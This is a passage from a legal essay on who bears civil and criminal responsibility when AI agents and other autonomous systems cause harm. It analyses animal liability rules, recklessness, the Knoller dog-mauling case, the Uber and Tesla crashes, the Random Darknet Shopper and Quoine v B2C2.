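Matthias treats unpredictability as a reason why nobody can justly be responsible. The most direct answer to him is the German rule for animals in general, which makes the keeper pay because animals are unpredictable. The rule would also cover the agent whose failures have no particular trigger, because the victim would not have to identify any special circumstances.

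The exception for working animals would undo much of this if a legislature copied it. Businesses run most of the agents that can do serious damage, and they could escape liability by proving that they took care. A private person who ran an agent as a hobby could not, although companies are usually better able to insure. The exception would still leave victims better off than ordinary negligence does, because the company would have the burden of proof, which matters when the evidence is in its own logs.

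Both the American and the German rules are limited to physical harm, so neither would help much with the financial losses that agents cause.

### Employees instead of animals

Legal scholar Anat Lior prefers a different comparison. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), she argues that the law should treat an AI system like an employee or other agent, and the person or company it acts for as the principal. She relies on *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes even a careful employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Lior uses the employment relationship as a model for deciding who pays, without making the AI system a legal person.

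Comparing AI agents to employees has clear advantages over comparing them to animals. People give employees written goals and let them choose the means, as they now do with AI agents but not with horses. The employer sets the task and gets the benefit, so it seems fair that the employer should bear the loss when the work goes wrong. Courts also wouldn't need to classify an agent as a tiger or a horse, or establish what its keeper knew about the species. And an employer may be liable for an employee's fraud or breach of confidence, wrongs that often cause only financial loss.

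Lior's approach has its own difficulties, because an employer is normally liable only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and software cannot be careless or dishonest in the legal sense. A court would have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a legal wrong. That question makes sense for an agent that sends a defamatory email, but less sense for one that fails in a way no human would. The animal rules don't raise this question, so nobody had to show that Jester behaved unreasonably.

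The employer is also liable only for what the employee does as part of the job. If a delivery driver abandons the route and causes an accident on a private trip, the employer may not have to pay. A deployer could similarly argue that an agent deployed to tidy a database was acting outside its task when it started trading shares. A keeper can't make this argument under the Animals Act, because an escape from the field is exactly the kind of event that makes keepers liable.

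## A fatal dog attack, two fatal car crashes and recklessness

The Henleys had to pay for what their horse did, but the court did not find that they deserved blame. Someone who believes in the responsibility gap could therefore accept strict liability for keepers and still think that nobody is to blame when a machine does something unpredictable. Criminal law is a better test of that claim, because serious crimes normally require a guilty state of mind. In most accidents with AI agents nobody intends the harm, so the relevant state of mind is usually recklessness.

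### What makes a person reckless

Many US states have drawn on the Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code that the American Law Institute completed in 1962. Under section 2.02(2)(c), reproduced in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless about a result if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that his conduct will cause it. Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation, given the purpose of his conduct and the circumstances he knew about.

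A prosecutor therefore has to prove that the defendant was aware of the risk, that it was serious, and that it was not worth taking. Under the Code, someone who should have noticed such a risk but didn't is criminally negligent, not reckless. Causing a result "knowingly" is worse than either, and means being practically certain that it will happen.

English law also requires awareness, at least for criminal damage. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic bin and left. The fire spread to the shop and the buildings next to it and caused about £1 million of damage. Everyone accepted that neither boy had realised the fire might spread. But the trial judge, following precedent, told the jury to ask whether the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable adult, and the jury convicted them.

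The House of Lords quashed the convictions and abandoned that precedent. According to the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the judges accepted that such a person might be guilty of "stupidity or lack of imagination", but thought that neither should lead to conviction for a serious crime. A person is now reckless about a result only if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk. The High Court of Australia later noted that Lord Bingham, one of the judges in *R v G*, had considered and rejected the objection that this test would let too many people escape conviction by saying that the danger never crossed their minds.

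Neither test makes it a crime to take a risk for a good enough reason. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's drafter as saying that even a substantial risk need not be reckless if it serves "a proper purpose". In the example given, if a patient has no better chance, a surgeon may attempt an operation that will probably be fatal.

### What Marjorie Knoller had to know

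In 2000, Marjorie Knoller and her husband Robert Noel, both lawyers, brought two very large dogs called Bane and Hera to live in their sixth-floor flat in San Francisco. The California Supreme Court's *The People v. Marjorie Knoller* (2007) describes the warnings they had received. The dogs' previous keeper told Knoller that they had killed her sheep, and later told the couple that Hera ought to be shot. A vet wrote to Knoller that the dogs had no training, would be "a liability in any household", and reminded him of a recent attack in which a boy lost an arm.

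The dogs then threatened someone or got out of control about 30 times. Hera bit a neighbour. Both dogs charged at a postman, who feared for his life. Bane bit Noel's finger during a dogfight, and Noel needed surgery. One of the dogs bit the hand of Diane Whipple, who lived across the lobby. Neighbours suggested muzzles and a dog trainer advised training and a choke collar, but the couple ignored this advice. Knoller admitted in a letter that she was not strong enough to handle Bane.

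On 26 January 2001, Knoller took Bane up to the roof without a muzzle. When they returned, Whipple was at her door with her shopping, and the dogs attacked and killed her.

Knoller testified that she had no idea Bane would do such a thing. "How can you anticipate something like that?" she asked. This is close to the defence that Matthias gives the makers of learning machines. The jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder. It also convicted her and Noel, who was not there during the attack, of involuntary manslaughter and of owning a mischievous animal that killed someone.

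The murder charge depended on implied malice, which in California can make an unintended killing murder. Three courts applied three different tests of what Knoller had to be aware of:

| Court | What Knoller had to be aware of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court | A high probability that someone would die | New trial on the murder charge |
| California Court of Appeal | A risk of serious bodily injury | Order for a new trial reversed |
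| California Supreme Court | That her conduct endangered human life | Trial court told to reconsider |

The trial judge thought Knoller knew that the dogs would hurt somebody one day, but not that they would probably kill. The California Supreme Court held that murder didn't require her to know that death was probable, so the judge's test was too strict. It also held that the Court of Appeal's test was too lenient, because it required only awareness of a risk of serious injury. Implied malice requires a person to be aware that they are endangering someone else's life.

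In 2008 a different trial judge reinstated the murder conviction and sentenced Knoller to 15 years to life. She had already served 33 months for manslaughter, according to the ABA Journal's *Ruling Expected Soon in Dog-Mauling Appeal*.

Under each test, it was enough that Knoller knew the danger and walked Bane anyway. She did not have to foresee the attack on Whipple. Even the trial judge, whose test was the most favourable to her, "totally" rejected the argument that she had to know, when she left the flat, that she was going to kill someone that morning. Death also did not have to be likely on any particular walk. Bane had lived in the building for about five months without killing anyone, so the chance on a given day was presumably small.

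Implied malice is a more serious state of mind than ordinary recklessness. Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless killing is normally manslaughter and is murder only if it shows extreme indifference to human life. So if someone can be guilty of murder without foreseeing the particular event, it is hard to see why unpredictability alone should rule out recklessness.

Some people know that they are doing something risky without thinking through what could go wrong. Ferzan (2001) calls this opaque recklessness and argues that the Code's definition of recklessness does not cover it. If such people deserve punishment, the law would need a wider definition or a new category. Many users of AI agents probably fit this description. A user who gives an agent her email password may feel uneasy but never consider that it might send her client's medical history to a stranger.

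### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle, and changed the classification several times. Each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software could not predict her path. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. When it finally calculated that a collision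 was imminent, it delayed emergency braking for one second, because Uber's engineers wanted to avoid sudden stops for false alarms.

The Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber. The company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it did too little to stop safety drivers from becoming complacent.

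Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Endangerment is a crime of recklessness in Arizona, so Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, was the only person officially identified as reckless in the case.

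This does not prove that Uber was innocent. No court heard the case, and prosecutors often decline cases they don't expect to prove beyond reasonable doubt. Uber could have argued that road tests were necessary for a technology that might save many lives, and that it had put a human in the car to deal with the software's mistakes. A prosecutor could have replied that a bored person alone in a car that usually drives itself is a poor safeguard, and that Uber had chosen to remove the second person.

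### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was badly injured.

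McGee admitted that he had taken his eyes off the road and that he knew driving safely was still his job. He had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's 45 mph setting. Tesla argued that he was the sole cause of the crash. The plaintiffs replied that his carelessness was foreseeable because Autopilot made drivers complacent. One of their experts conceded that it was speculative whether McGee would have reached for his phone without Autopilot. But another testified that video from the car indicated that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the SUV and Angulo.

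In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, reports that the jury set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of that $129 million was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

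The two awards against Tesla involve different kinds of responsibility. The trial concerned strict product liability, so the plaintiffs could get compensation without proving that Tesla was careless. Florida allows punitive damages only if there is clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Gross negligence means conduct so reckless or careless that it shows conscious disregard for, or indifference to, other people's lives, safety or rights. In car-defect cases, Florida's courts ask whether the manufacturer showed a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter".

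Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) decided that a reasonable jury could find this. After investigating a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that Tesla limit the system to the conditions for which it was designed. There was evidence that Tesla could have set this limit with geofencing, which uses a car's location to control where a feature works, but chose not to. The plaintiffs relied on Tesla's knowledge that inattentive drivers were using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and did not have to show that Tesla could have predicted McGee, his phone or that junction.

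Earlier that year, in *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court had refused to allow a claim for punitive damages over Autopilot. It found no evidence that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its system was likely to kill or seriously injure people, and it described the technology as state of the art. Judge Bloom distinguished *Banner* because her case had fuller evidence, particularly on what Tesla had known and could have changed. The two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same product, and much depended on how well the plaintiffs had documented what Tesla knew.

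Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, listed the case as pending that summer.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues in a brief to the appeals court that punitive damages are unjustified if a manufacturer complied with industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than someone else. It claims that all three apply to Tesla. It also argues that the award is too large. Florida usually caps punitive damages at three times compensation, so whether the award exceeds the cap depends on whether the court counts only Tesla's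 share of the compensation or the full amount. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, well below the award, but three times the full amount is $387 million.

Neither car was an AI agent in the sense used here, because neither system could take a broad goal and work out its own steps with a company's passwords and money. Uber's test car drove a set route under continuous human supervision. Autopilot kept a car in its lane and adjusted its speed. Claims Journal's *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025) reported that Tesla has said such features do not make its cars autonomous. The cases are still useful because people built, sold and supervised a system whose particular errors they could not predict, and courts and prosecutors had to decide whom to blame.

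### When is it reckless to run an AI agent?

Awareness should be fairly easy to prove against a developer that has measured how often its agent misbehaves. If the developer publishes the result, a deployer who reads it is aware of the risk too. Much like the vet's letter to Knoller, a published evaluation makes it hard to claim that nobody knew of the danger, even though it cannot predict what the agent will do on a given day.

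A user who never read the evaluation may be unaware of the danger, and under *R v G* she would then not be reckless, however obvious the danger was to experts. This gives companies an incentive not to test, though a limited one, because a manager who cancels a test for fear of what it might show is already aware of some risk. A company that never thought about the danger could still be sued for negligence, or prosecuted for an offence that requires only criminal negligence.

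The defendant must also have known of a risk of the specific harm that the crime covers. Suppose that a hospital's developer knows that its scheduling agent sometimes ignores instructions, and one day the agent cancels an urgent operation and the patient dies. The developer may not have realized that ignoring instructions might endanger a life, so a prosecutor would need evidence that someone had made the connection, perhaps an email pointing out that the agent could cancel surgery. For many of the losses that agents cause, even proof of recklessness would not be enough, because there is no general crime of recklessly losing other people's money.

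The Code does not specify how likely a harm must be for the risk to count as "substantial", and the answer depends on which decision is being judged. If an agent causes a serious harm once in 10,000 runs, a user who runs it once takes a small risk, while a company that launches it for 50,000 runs can expect about five such harms. The company could therefore be reckless even if the user is not, although the failure rate is the same.

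It would go too far to say that the company causes the harm knowingly just because it is practically certain that some run will fail. The builder of a long tunnel may be almost certain that a worker will die during the project, but we don't usually say that the builder knowingly kills. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* suggests, for a similar problem in civil law, that this sort of certainty should count only if the victim is a particular person or belongs to a small group. Statistical knowledge is better evidence of recklessness than of knowingly causing harm, but it doesn't settle whether the risk was justified.

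#### Usefulness as a justification

Developers have a serious argument that an agent which helps doctors find drug interactions may save more patients than it harms, and that a rule that treated every known failure rate as reckless would also treat most medicine and transport as reckless. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in the Tesla appeal, similarly warns that large verdicts will discourage companies from introducing technology that makes driving safer. It also points out that precautions have risks, since a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake for hazards that do not exist and be hit from behind.

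But a product's usefulness does not justify every risk that comes with it. Autopilot may be useful on motorways even if there is no good reason to let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. The relevant comparison is between the product with a given precaution and without it. If a coding agent would be almost as useful without permission to delete backups, its general usefulness is a weak excuse for granting that permission. The excuse is much stronger if the precaution would make the agent useless or create a different danger.

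It also matters who benefits. The surgeon's patient takes the risk in the hope of being cured, and normally consents. Herzberg gained nothing from Uber's test and had not agreed to take part. Society may still accept risks to bystanders, as it does with ordinary cars, but a company that decides on its own to impose such risks should need a better reason than getting its product to market sooner.

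The Washington Legal Foundation emphasises compliance with industry standards, which is reasonable evidence of care in a mature industry. It is weaker evidence for AI agents, because the standards are new and the leading developers may all be taking the same risk. Similarly, Knoller's defence would hardly have been stronger if her neighbours had kept equally dangerous dogs.

### Knowledge scattered within a company

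Knoller had received the warnings, knew about the earlier bites, and held the leash. In a company, this knowledge and control may be divided among several people. For example, a tester might know that an agent sometimes deletes files it should keep, a salesperson that a hospital has bought it, and an engineer that someone has switched off the confirmation step. None of them knows enough to be aware of the risk to patients, so none of them is reckless, although the company as a whole has all the information needed to recognize it.

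This problem is much older than AI. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep, and an official inquiry found failings at every level of the company. A manslaughter prosecution of the company collapsed in 1990. English law then allowed a company to be convicted only if a senior individual was personally guilty, and responsibility was so scattered that the judge found insufficient evidence against any such person.

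Parliament eventually responded with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. A company can now be guilty if the way it organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care, provided that senior management played a substantial part in the breach. The prosecutor does not have to prove that any one senior manager is guilty of manslaughter. The Act covers only deaths, so it would not apply if an agent destroyed a company's records.

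American law takes a different approach. The Model Penal Code's definition of a "person" can include a corporation, but for most serious crimes the Code requires that the board or a senior manager at least recklessly tolerated the offence. Some courts have added employees' knowledge together. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that a bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew. Other courts have been sceptical. Adding up what employees knew can show that a company had the information, but recklessness means disregarding a risk that someone has recognised, and three people who never spoke to each other may have had the relevant facts between them without any of them recognising the risk.

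Sometimes the knowledge is less scattered than it first appears. The Board addressed its recommendation about Autopilot to Tesla itself. The news site The Information later reported that Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber, emailed executives five days before the Tempe crash to warn that test cars were routinely having accidents. A company that runs AI agents could make such warnings less likely to be overlooked by naming one person who must see the test results, the permissions and the incident reports before launch. That person would then know enough about the risks to be reckless if they ignored them, which would make the job uncomfortable but would probably also make the arrangement safer.

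### The person nearest the machine

If a company's knowledge is hard to prove, a prosecutor may turn to the person whose mistake is easiest to prove. That person may end up in what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Much of the blame fell on them, although years of relying on automation had given them little practice at flying by hand.

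Tempe fits this pattern quite well. Vasquez faced prison, while the company that had designed the software, disabled the factory brakes and left her alone in the car was never charged. The trial judge in Knoller's case was similarly troubled that only she faced a murder charge. The judge thought her husband, Noel, was more culpable because he knew she could not control the dogs and left her to walk them. The California Supreme Court replied that prosecutors may bring a more serious charge against the person immediately responsible for a death.

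In the Key Largo case, by contrast, the jury gave McGee twice as large a share of the fault as Tesla, but only Tesla was punished. This shows that a court can look beyond the nearest human if the plaintiffs have enough money and evidence. The case only partly answers Elish, though, because the punishment was financial, no individual at Tesla was found to be at fault, and the appeals court may still reverse the verdict.

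A different reply is that Vasquez had done something wrong. Her job was to watch the road, and she was streaming television. She and Uber could both have been reckless, since blaming one doesn't reduce the blame the other deserves. Elish's objection is more convincing as a complaint about the people who escape blame than as a defence of everyone who receives it. It also counts against the existence of a responsibility gap, because if the wrong person is taking the blame, someone else must deserve it, or at least a larger share of it.

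With AI agents, the nearest human will often be an employee who approves their actions. Suppose a bank asks one clerk to approve 600 payments an hour from an agent, which leaves six seconds for each, and she approves a disastrous one. The legal test gives her a reasonable defence, because it compares her with a law-abiding person in her situation, and few people could check a payment properly in six seconds. A manager who set that pace after reading that the agent sometimes pays the wrong account would have a weaker defence.

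## A bot that shopped at random, a trading program and what their makers knew

Unlike Marjorie Knoller's dogs or Uber's test car, the Random Darknet Shopper was designed to act at random. The artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work together as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, built the program, which had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week. The World (2015) reported that once a week the bot picked a random item on Agora, a market on the darknet (the part of the internet that hides its users' identities), paid for it and had it mailed to the Kunst Halle, a gallery in St. Gallen, Switzerland. The gallery put the purchases on display.

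According to Kunsthaus Zürich's *Refuse to be Human*, random selection guaranteed a wide range of goods from the thousands on offer. Between October 2014 and January 2015 the bot bought 12 items, including fake jeans, a baseball cap with a hidden camera and a scan of a Hungarian passport. The sixth order was a pack of ten ecstasy pills from Germany.

### Why the prosecutors dropped the case

On 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the St. Gallen public prosecutor's office seized the work. The artists understood that the aim was to destroy the drugs before they could endanger anyone. Three months later the prosecutors returned everything except the pills, which had tested positive for MDMA, and brought no charges (Gorton, 2015, *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge*).

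The prosecutors' reasons are known mainly from the artists' summary of the order, which Vice quoted. They accepted that possessing the ecstasy was "a reasonable means for the purpose of sparking public debate". They also thought the public interest in the questions the work raised justified displaying the drugs, despite a small risk to other people. According to Geere's *Robot arrested and released after buying ecstasy online*, an official told CNBC that the pills had been kept safe and the artists had never meant to sell or take them.

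None of these reasons depends on randomness, since they would apply equally if Weisskopf had chosen the pills herself for the same exhibition. They are also reasons for excusing the artists from punishment, which would hardly be necessary if nobody had been responsible for the pills. The artists themselves accepted responsibility, saying in an interview that Sophos quoted, "we are responsible for everything the bot does, as we executed the code".

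Weisskopf made a different argument to Vice, that the artists had never possessed the drugs because nobody had found any in their pockets. This is weak, since the pills were on show in the artists' own exhibition and the artists had described themselves as the legal owners. Chance also no longer played a part by then. Once someone opened the parcel, the artists knew what was in it, and they left the pills on display.

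Randomness could matter only to the purchase itself. A spokesman for Britain's National Crime Agency called the question of criminal guilt for a random purchase "very unusual" and said the answer would depend on the case, according to Techdirt's *Autonomous Bot Seized For Illegal Purchases* (2015).

### Accepting an outcome one thinks possible

Under article 12 of the Swiss Criminal Code, a person is normally guilty of a serious offence only if he commits it wilfully. He acts wilfully if he "regards the realisation of the act as being possible and accepts this" (in the English text that Lawbrary publishes), even if he does not want the result. Lawyers call this conditional intent.

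Conditional intent is close to negligence, which the same article defines as failing to consider the consequences of one's conduct, or disregarding them, through a culpable lack of care. Someone who recognises a danger but carelessly trusts that nothing will happen is negligent, while someone who recognises it and is prepared to put up with the result acts wilfully. Courts infer which attitude a defendant had from the circumstances, including how large a risk he knew he was taking. Unlike conditional intent, recklessness doesn't require the defendant to have been prepared to put up with the result.

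The artists sent the bot to a market well known for selling drugs and put no limits on what it could buy. In Exposing the Invisible's *Anonymity*, Smoljo describes the aim as "a piece of art which is out of our control". It is hard to believe that they thought an illegal purchase was impossible. There is also good evidence that they accepted one, because they exhibited the pills that arrived and let the bot make six more purchases. A defence lawyer might have argued that they hadn't thought seriously about drugs before the sixth order, but that argument would not work for the seventh.

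Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, use the case to compare several possible states of mind. In one version, the artists neither intend nor anticipate a drug purchase but could have foreseen it if they had been careful. They would then be guilty only if recklessness or negligence is enough for the offence. This version is probably too kind to the real artists. If they foresaw the purchase and accepted it, Swiss law would treat it as intentional, even though a random draw selected the pills.

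### A killing in a game of chance

A defendant could reply that he accepted only a risk, and that chance determined the outcome. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld a murder conviction in *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), a case where that reply should have been at its strongest.

James Malone, aged 17, and William Long, aged 13, were friends. Malone suggested a game of "Russian poker", a form of Russian roulette, and Long told him to go ahead. Malone held a revolver loaded with one cartridge against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull, and Long died two days later. The jury accepted that Malone had not meant to kill him but convicted him of second-degree murder. He received a sentence of five to ten years.

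The trial judge had told the jury to acquit Malone if the death was accidental. The Supreme Court said this instruction was wrong because it confused the act with its result. The death was accidental in that Malone did not intend it, but he knew the gun was loaded, and he pressed it against his friend and pulled the trigger on purpose. He was guilty because he had intentionally done an "uncalled-for act" in callous disregard of the harm it was likely to cause.

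The court described the consequences as "at least sixty per cent certain". It evidently assumed that the cartridge was equally likely to be in any of the five chambers, which gives three pulls a 3/5 chance of firing it. The probability would have been 1 − (4/5)³, or about 49%, if Malone had spun the cylinder before each pull, and 20% if he had pulled the trigger only once. The court did not say that any of these differences would matter, and it is hard to imagine the judges acquitting someone who killed a friend with one pull.

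Vice wondered whether prosecutors could fairly charge the Swiss artists over the bot's one illegal purchase, since nearly all of its purchases were legal. The case answers that doubt too, because Malone's first two pulls of the trigger were harmless and that didn't excuse the third. The court also quoted William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who gave firing a gun into a crowd as an example of murder, even though the gunman doesn't know whom he will hit.

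*Malone* is less helpful on what a defendant has to know. Malone testified that he had put the cartridge next to the firing position and did not expect the gun to go off. If that was true, he misunderstood the mechanism and did not think he was gambling. The court relied partly on what a person in his position "must reasonably anticipate", an objective standard, unlike the English test in *R v G*.

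### When illegal goods are rare

Suppose the Shopper makes 12 independent purchases and its makers know what share of the goods on the market is illegal. The formula for repeated runs of an agent then gives the chance of at least one illegal purchase. The other columns show how the makers would probably fare under each standard.

| Illegal share | Chance in 12 purchases | Conditional intent | Recklessness | Negligence |
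|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 99.98% | Almost certainly | Yes, unless justified | Yes, unless justified |
| 1% | 11.4% | Only if they accepted the outcome | Depends on the harm and their reasons | Yes, if they omitted an easy precaution |
| One in a million | 0.0012% | Very unlikely | No | No |

If half the goods are illegal, running the bot for 12 weeks is almost the same as deciding to buy something illegal. Someone who did this could not credibly claim to have hoped the bot would buy only legal goods.

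At 1%, the result depends much more on the user's attitude. Artists who intend to exhibit whatever arrives have accepted the pills, even if they think them unlikely. A student who uses the same bot to furnish her room and would hand any drugs to the police knows of the same risk but has not accepted them. She could still be reckless if the risk is serious enough. A 1% chance of ten pills in a locked display case might be tolerable for a good exhibition, but a 1% chance of explosives arriving at a public gallery would not be.

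Negligence is easier to establish at this level, since a list of banned words or a quick look at each order before payment would take almost no effort. But Swiss law punishes negligence only if the particular offence provides for it. Lawbrary's *Swiss Criminal Code* shows the same limit in Article 13, on mistakes of fact. So the student may have been careless without committing a crime. The legislature chose to punish only some kinds of carelessness, and the result would be the same if she had clicked on the wrong item herself.

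At one in a million, the chance of an illegal purchase in the whole run is about 1 in 83,000. On a literal reading of article 12, someone who knows of this possibility and doesn't care might have accepted it. A court would presumably want much better evidence, since otherwise many ordinary online shoppers would have conditional intent. The risk is also too small for taking it to be reckless, and reasonable care doesn't require people to prevent every conceivable outcome. Nobody would then deserve blame for buying the pills, but that is no stranger than when a customer orders a lamp from a reputable shop and finds drugs that someone else hid in the box.

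There are two exceptions. First, someone who builds the bot because she hopes it will buy drugs intends the purchase, however unlikely it is. Lagioia and Sartor explain that the law treats a person who commits a crime through an innocent agent, such as a young child, as the perpetrator, and they would say the same of a person who deliberately uses a bot to commit one. Second, a company that runs the bot for a million customers, making 12 purchases for each, should expect about 12 illegal purchases, so it has a weaker excuse for omitting a cheap filter.

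All this assumes that the makers know roughly what the bot might do. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, call the Swiss case relatively straightforward and imagine a harder one. A program called Random Shopper buys necessities for college dorms, at first only from Amazon. It learns from users that other sites are cheaper and that "necessities" can mean more than it first did, and it eventually buys ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. Abbott and Sarch call cases in which no identifiable person has acted with criminal culpability "Hard AI Crimes". Lagioia and Sartor conclude that no one could be prosecuted if no one was at fault, though someone might still have to pay compensation.

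Random Shopper is a hard case because of what it learned, and a program that learned the same things without any random element would be just as hard to deal with. Abbott and Sarch seriously consider punishing the AI itself but reject the idea, because modest changes to criminal law and perhaps wider civil liability would achieve much the same result with less disruption.

### A trading program without any randomness

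The Swiss artists understood the risk they were taking, although they could not predict what their bot would buy. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a program with no randomness produced a result its programmer had not expected.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, where B2C2 traded using software written by one of its founders, Maxime Boonen. Boonen had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for when the software could not get enough market data. On 19 April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems left very few orders on the exchange, and B2C2's program switched to its fallback price. Quoine's platform then automatically closed the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed funds, which meant buying ether at whatever price was available. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per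 ether.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the Singapore International Commercial Court held Quoine liable for breach of contract and breach of trust. In 2020, the Court of Appeal overturned the breach of trust finding but upheld the breach of contract finding by four to one. Fountain Court Chambers summarised the appeal decision in *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

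Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that a contract is void at common law if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it. In the leading Singapore case, customers rushed to order printers that a website offered for S$66 when the real price was S$3,854, and the courts refused to enforce the sales. Those customers were people who could recognise a mistake. The trades on Quoine's exchange, however, took place between computer programs while no one at B2C2 was watching, so it was unclear whose knowledge should count.

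The majority chose the programmer's knowledge. According to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, it reasoned that an algorithm works within parameters the programmer sets and generally does only what it was programmed to do. The court therefore asked whether Boonen knew, or should be treated as knowing, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. It found that he had not known. It also held that the customers' mistake was about how the platform worked, not about a term of the contract.

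The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the software. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the Court of Appeal extended the relevant period to the formation of each contract. This is a sensible change for any program that runs unattended. A programmer who discovers a fault after writing the program should not be able to profit from it in later trades just because he didn't know about it when he wrote the program.

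Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He thought the majority's question was too narrow for trades that no human sees when they happen. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader who knew of these trades at the time would have concluded. Such a trader would have realized from a price 250 times the market rate that something had gone badly wrong, so Lord Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades.

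### How much depends on a program being deterministic

The trial judge, Simon Thorley, stressed that the programs in the case were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, and had no minds of their own. He left open how the law should treat an AI system that might be said to have a mind of its own. The Court of Appeal also framed its test for contracts made by deterministic algorithms.

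Because the program was deterministic, it was easy to trace the price back to a number that Boonen had typed, but this did not mean that he had foreseen the trades. The test also does not quite depend on determinism. If his program had drawn its fallback price at random from between 8 and 12 bitcoin, it would no longer have been deterministic, but the court could have asked almost the same question, namely whether Boonen knew that only a mistaken person would accept any price in that range.

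A language model is the opposite case, because even if its operator makes it fully repeatable, nobody typed in the price it will offer, and nobody can work out that price by reading its parameters. The majority's test therefore depends less on whether a program is deterministic than on whether a human chose its possible outputs, or at least understood them.

The majority's test works badly for an agent whose only instruction is to trade profitably. Its developer may know that it makes an absurd offer once in 10,000 trades but know nothing about the offer in dispute. A court applying the test literally would usually find that no one had the required knowledge, so the contract would stand and the agent's owner would keep the windfall. Someone would still bear the loss, but companies would benefit from understanding their agents as little as possible. Lord Mance's question avoids this problem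 because it is about the trade itself, and it works equally well whether the price came from a formula, a random draw or a neural network. His question gives less guidance when a price is merely odd, for example 20% below the market.

The same distinction applies in criminal law. Conditional intent, recklessness and negligence can apply even when a program's outputs are random, because they concern what a person knew, or should have known, about a risk when she released the program or let it keep running. Rules that require knowledge of a particular fact are much harder to satisfy in such cases. In English law, a person is guilty of handling stolen goods only if she knows or believes that they are stolen. Someone whose shopping agent buys a stolen laptop would normally escape conviction even if she knew that a few of the laptops on the site were stolen, because a general suspicion is not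 enough. But if the agent buys ecstasy and she keeps the pills after opening the parcel, she knows what she has, and it no longer matters how the agent chose them.

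## A leaking tank car and the test for ultrahazardous activity

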